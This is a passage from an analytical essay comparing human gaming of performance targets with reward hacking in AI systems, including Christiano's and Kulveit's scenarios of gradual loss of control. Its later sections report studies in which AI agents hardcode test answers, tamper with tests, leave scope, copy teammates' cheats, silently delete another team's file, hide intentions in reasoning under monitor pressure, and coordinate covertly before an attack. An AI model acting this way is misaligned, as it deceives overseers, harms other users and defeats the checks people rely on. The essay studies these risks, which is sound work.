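| 0 | 85 | 10 | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 5 | 77.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 95 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 1 |

The threshold effect is strongest with a uniform target, which the weak hospital may see no honest way to meet. Raising *w* weakens the threshold effect but strengthens the ratchet effect, and a mixed target has some of both. Soviet planners faced the same trade-off.

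In English health care, ambulance trusts showed a threshold effect, and research cited by Bevan and Hood found clear ratchet effects in cost targets in the 1990s.

A government can avoid the cut-off by rewarding every additional point, and avoid the ratchet by promising not to raise the baseline. But hospitals have to believe the promise, which was the difficulty with the Soviet bonus reform of 1971. The government could also compare each hospital with the average of the others, so that a hospital's own success would not raise its target, but then every false report would make the honest hospitals look worse.

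### How long detection and repair took

| Case | How long the gaming ran | Exposure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| English waiting lists | Three years or more at three of nine trusts | Audit report in 2001 | Checks in 2002 still found deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts |
| Gujarat audits | Unknown, under a scheme begun in 1996 | Measured in an experiment in 2009–10 | Reports changed in the first season under the new system |
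| Chinese air readings | From 2001 or earlier | Public doubts grew from 2008 | Reported pollution jumped as soon as cities automated, mostly in 2013–14 |
| Police-recorded crime | Gap with the survey grew after 2006–07 | Statistics office in 2013 | About 92 percent of reported crime recorded by around 2022 |

Reported pollution rose almost as soon as the rules changed for auditors in Gujarat and monitoring stations in China. Getting the rules changed took much longer, even where the problem was widely known. Before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The English and Welsh crime figures took longer to fix than the pollution figures because thousands of officers had to change how they recorded what people told them.

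New gaming can also appear years before anyone documents it. Chinese cities increased their business with their monitoring firms within three years of the 2016 reform, but Fisman and colleagues' study of this practice dates from 2026. They used a public database of government contracts going back to 2015. In 2024, after they had collected their data, the database restricted public access to contracts from the previous three years.

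## How far the comparison with AI systems holds

Most of these repairs took years, but officials who decided to act still had the power to do so. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a future in which they would lose that power. AI systems would do most of society's work and pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Critics answer that this is ordinary institutional failure on a larger scale, and that societies notice and repair such failures.

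### Christiano's scenario

Trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure soon after acting, such as persuading a voter, but it can't show what would help the voter choose wisely. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, the same gap that American detectives exploited in the 1960s. He expects machine learning to widen such gaps, because a computer can try far more strategies than a police chief. He predicts that companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces would make people feel safe by hiding their own failures.

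At first people would notice these problems, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. As the system grew more complex, they would have to hand these repairs to AI systems too, which would again pursue something easy to measure. Eventually any large reform would meet resistance from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". This would be distributed adversariality, because the resistance would not require any of the systems to want power or coordinate with the others.

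The second half of the essay describes a scenario in which training also produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would score well, because good performance is how they gain influence, and a test for good behavior might select those that imitate it best. The human cases are less useful here, because few of the people involved were hostile to the purpose of their work.

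On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. Once they had delegated it to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI workers, would oppose going back.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in a 2025 paper on *gradual disempowerment*. According to the summary in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems outperform them in one role after another, without any sudden seizure of control. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labor, for example, has less reason to serve them.

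### Would societies notice and repair it?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Christiano's scenario did not fit what economists had found in decades of studying how agents fail their principals. Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes Hanson's example of a twelve-year-old who inherits a fortune or a kingdom and needs agents to manage it. Hanson thinks it is far from obvious that the child does worse, on average, with more capable agents.

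The cases in earlier sections partly support Hanson. English hospitals knew far more about medicine than the ministers who set their targets, and they gamed some of those targets, but they also saved lives. But a rich child lives in a society with courts and other adults who can check the accounts, and Armstrong argues that we cannot count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) examines whether economists' models could settle the matter. Those models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, so they offer little guidance on the case that worries Christiano.

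Tom Davidson criticized the 2025 paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people may notice an AI system's attempt to seize power too late, but that a gradual problem gives them time to study it and respond, with help from AI systems. He also doubts that the heads of a few governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them. On this view, a small group of people is more likely to end up with power than humanity as a whole is to lose it.

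Slow harm gives people time to act, but they have often wasted it, as they did with the early warnings about American veterans' waiting times and with Gujarat's unreliable pollution audits. In both cases the people best placed to act gained from the false figures, or at least lost nothing. Davidson points out that in the most extreme version of the scenario everyone loses, so everyone would have a strong reason to fix it. But leaders may do well for a long time before they lose anything.

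Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that critics keep relying on some other institution to fix the problem. They say that if AI weakens people's economic power, the state will redistribute the money, and if the state stops listening, culture and democratic institutions will hold it to account. Soviet supervision failed in much the same way, because each level that might have corrected a false report also needed the plan to succeed. But handing the job to someone else sometimes works, as it did in Gujarat, because the auditors' new paymaster had no stake in making a plant look clean.

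Jedlička objects to gradual scenarios for a different reason. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that slows the decline, and they show societies sliding toward catastrophe without organized opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, form coalitions and fight over it, perhaps before the technology arrives. That criticism of the scenarios seems right, and newspapers, unions and angry patients did expose a good deal of gaming. But conflict does not guarantee a good remedy. Public anger over the Riazan meat scandal brought new penalties for false accounting but did not change the system of targets.

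The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for continuity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep control of, and expect it to spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that they looked only at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The quotas that employers set for AI use in 2025 and 2026 fit that reply better, although several employers reversed course within months, which is some support for continuity.

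### Why human gaming is the middle case

Past repairs are weak evidence about AI systems if the harm did not adapt while people were fixing it. When engineers strengthen a bridge, for example, the bridge does not change in response to get around the repair. Christiano explains that suppressing a harm that does adapt depends on having information that the harmful system lacks.

Societies have repaired harms caused by people who adapt, as well as passive harms such as soot. These people include the factory owners and auditors in Gujarat and the Chinese officials who found new ways to falsify air-quality readings. People who game targets adapt, sometimes strategically and sometimes only because the methods that escape detection spread. But they are about as clever as the people checking on them, work at the same speed, and worry about losing their jobs.

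Gaming therefore offers useful evidence for both sides, since people can reduce a harm that adapts but can take a decade to start. In Christiano's scenario, the gamers are also faster, more numerous and harder to understand. Judging whether people would still manage requires considering each of those differences separately.

### Reward hacking and the curve that turns down

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and a score, called the reward, strengthens whatever worked. NIST, the American standards agency, describes *reward hacking* as training that settles on unintended solutions with a high reward. The term also covers finished systems that cheat on a test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, often write programs that contain the expected test answers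 instead of solving the problem, and that some tamper with the test itself.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far a system can optimize for a proxy before it does worse on the real goal. Developers often use a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. Gao and colleagues treated one large reward model's ratings as the true scores and trained smaller reward models on them to serve as proxies. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked them against the large model. Both scores rose at first, but after a point the proxy's score kept rising while the true score fell.

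The simplest way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy rates highest. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the true score roughly follows:

true score = d × (p − q × d)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones, while *p* and *q* depend on the proxy. For the best of *n* answers, d² = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of p = 1 and q = 0.25, the formula gives:

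| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The answer that the proxy rates highest out of a million is much worse than the one it rates highest out of ten. Most of the early gains come from answers that really are better. Once the search has used those up, the proxy's top-rated answers are increasingly ones it overrates. Something similar may have happened in New Zealand's emergency departments, where gaming intensified after hospitals had made the easier improvements. The earlier example with β, *h* and *k* had no such turning point, because gaming stayed in fixed proportion to real work.

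The true score rose higher before falling when the proxy was larger or trained on more data. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced the problem without removing it, because the models tended to make the same errors. Principals who add more indicators face the same problem. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found similar declines with training methods that don't use a separate reward model.

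All of this work needed a stand-in for the truth to plot actual performance alongside the measured score. A hospital regulator or a company using AI usually sees only the measured score.

### How often current agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table also draws on InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

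| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent's task was to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The deletion did free up space, so this was output distortion, not a false report.

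The cheating rate varies nearly 80-fold between models on the same tasks. Gray Swan chose scenarios that would reveal cheating, so these percentages do not measure how often the models cheat in everyday use. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. That protects the measure for now, but developers who want to rank well in public have a reason to train for tests like these.

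Other tests have found more cheating among the leading developers' models. All five models that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated at least some of the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

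### How one cheat leads to others

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. In its 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing a program just to satisfy the faulty test.

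Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7 percent cheated when working alone, while 33 percent of those in teams cheated in the first round, before there was anyone to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that work is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

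The agents could also read a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of those who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record.

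Vaid suggests that the record may work as permission to cheat, or may simply supply a method that passes. Many people who gamed targets got both at once, like the American schedulers whose colleagues showed them how to enter a false date. Permission cannot fully explain the copying, because most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. It still matters, because agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was marked as accepted.

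To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. The share of other agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. It was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2 percent among the rest. Warnings from honest agents limited the overall share to 12 percent.

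The habit did not last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. But when Vaid gave single agents a new problem within the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 percent if they had not. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated in 39 percent of cases. All the tasks were programming problems with a single fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore show that cheating can spread this way, but not how often it does in ordinary work.

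### The comparison, point by point

| | People judged by a target | AI agents | Correction is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands, sometimes millions | Possibly billions | Harder |
| Variety | Everyone differs | Copies of a model share its dispositions | Easier if developers know the flaw, harder if they don't |
| Speed | Weeks to years | Often minutes or hours | Easier in tests, harder in use |
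| Cost of gaming | Effort, skill and nerve | Often a few lines of code | Harder, unless designers close the loophole |
| Conscience and fear | Restrain most people | Depend on training | Uncertain |
| Collusion | Risky, since anyone may talk | Copies may all behave alike | Probably harder |
| Inspection and retraining | Slow and partial | Complete records, changeable models | Easier, while the records stay honest |

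#### Copies and speed

Suppose a school district has 1,000 teachers and 50 of them cheat. Finding and replacing those 50 ends the cheating. A company that runs 1,000 copies of a model that cheats in 5 percent of runs will also get about 50 false results, but replacing the copies that produced them won't help, because the new copies will cheat just as often. The company has to change the model. If retraining lowers the rate to 1 percent, it does so in every copy at once, whereas a school district has no way to change all its teachers at once.

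Shared dispositions also make averages less reliable. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals, the correlation between errors was 0.25, and the average was typically off by about 5 minutes. With a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for copies of one model, it would typically be off by about 9.5 minutes. A principal can restore some variety by using models from several developers, since their rates of cheating differ widely.

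AI agents can spread a bad method in an afternoon, while Soviet factories had a year to respond to each new target. Researchers also benefit from this speed. Vaid could show thousands of agents the same cheat and change only the label, whereas nobody can rerun the Soviet plan for 1960 with a different quota. Speed helps whichever side finds a problem first, so it makes problems easier to correct before a system goes into use and harder to correct afterwards.

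#### The cost of gaming

The teachers who altered tests in Atlanta needed planning and nerve, but an AI agent that writes programs all day may be able to cheat by writing another program. Designers can sometimes make cheating harder with little effort, however. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent of runs to 0.8 percent. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

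Cheating also becomes more tempting when honest work gets harder. Models that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. American veterans' clinics likewise falsified dates when they had too few appointments to offer. A low rate of cheating on easy tasks may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will do on a task it cannot complete.

#### Conscience and fear of punishment

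Fear kept many Soviet managers' lies small, and conscience kept some New Zealand doctors from lying at all. An AI agent has no salary to lose, and anything in it that works like a conscience comes from its training. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with increasingly strict instructions. Listing forbidden acts and warning that cheating would mean automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Much of the remaining cheating had shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own computers, as gaming in Chinese cities shifted from altering readings to tampering with sensors.

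Training can produce strong restraint. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted, much as St George's hospital reported its own bad results. But in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats less may depend on the setting. When the British institute's testers asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web. Such answers are weaker evidence than whether a model follows the rules.

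#### Collusion

A human conspiracy is more likely to be exposed as it grows. In the earlier example, 12 people had only a 54 percent chance of keeping a secret, but 12 copies of a model that all respond alike could have a chance close to 95 percent. This uniformity could also help the principal, since if a model is trained to report cheating, every copy would report it.

Vaid's networks show that cheating can spread among agents without a conspiracy, but agents may also conspire. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that OpenAI's internal agents communicated and worked together before they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

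#### Inspection and retraining

Developers can monitor an AI agent more closely than a school inspector can monitor a teacher during a test, because they can record every action the agent takes and much of its written reasoning. Thaman found an explicit rationale for the cheat in 72 percent of cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that AI judges were highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating in programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added little.

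Developers can lose this advantage if they base rewards on the model's reasoning. In a 2025 experiment that Vaid describes, Bowen Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's reasoning and caught reward hacking. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and optimized hard, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. This closely matches Campbell's first law, so a model's reasoning, like the satellite data on China's air, may be most useful when no reward depends on it.

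Retraining can also teach models the wrong behavior. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. The developer who decides whether to retrain is also an agent, with customers and investors to impress. In Kouremetis's tests, models passed 41.5 percent of tasks under ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. A developer who eliminates the cheating will appear to have made the product worse, like the Chicago police chief whose honest record-keeping tripled the number of recorded larcenies.

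### What the human record can and cannot predict

Several patterns from schools and factories have already appeared in AI experiments. Blocking one way to cheat shifts some of the cheating to another, cheating increases when the target can't be met honestly, and a check becomes less reliable once rewards depend on it. These patterns require only an imperfect measure and something that adapts to it, whether by thought or by selection, so they will probably hold for future systems.

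The human record is a poor guide to how much cheating to expect from AI systems. About one in 20 Chicago classes showed signs of cheating, but that rate depended on the consciences, fears and opportunities of particular teachers. No one could have predicted from those teachers whether a given AI model would cheat in 1 percent of runs or in 60 percent.

The historical cases also provide no evidence about what happens when the agents understand the checks better than anyone who runs them. Soviet managers knew more than the planners about their own factories, but not about everything else. In the cases that ended well, someone the gamers couldn't influence had a second measurement, such as a satellite reading or a survey of crime victims, and someone else had the authority to act on it. If AI systems operated the satellites, conducted the surveys and advised the officials, there might be nobody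 independent to carry out a repair that worked in Gujarat.
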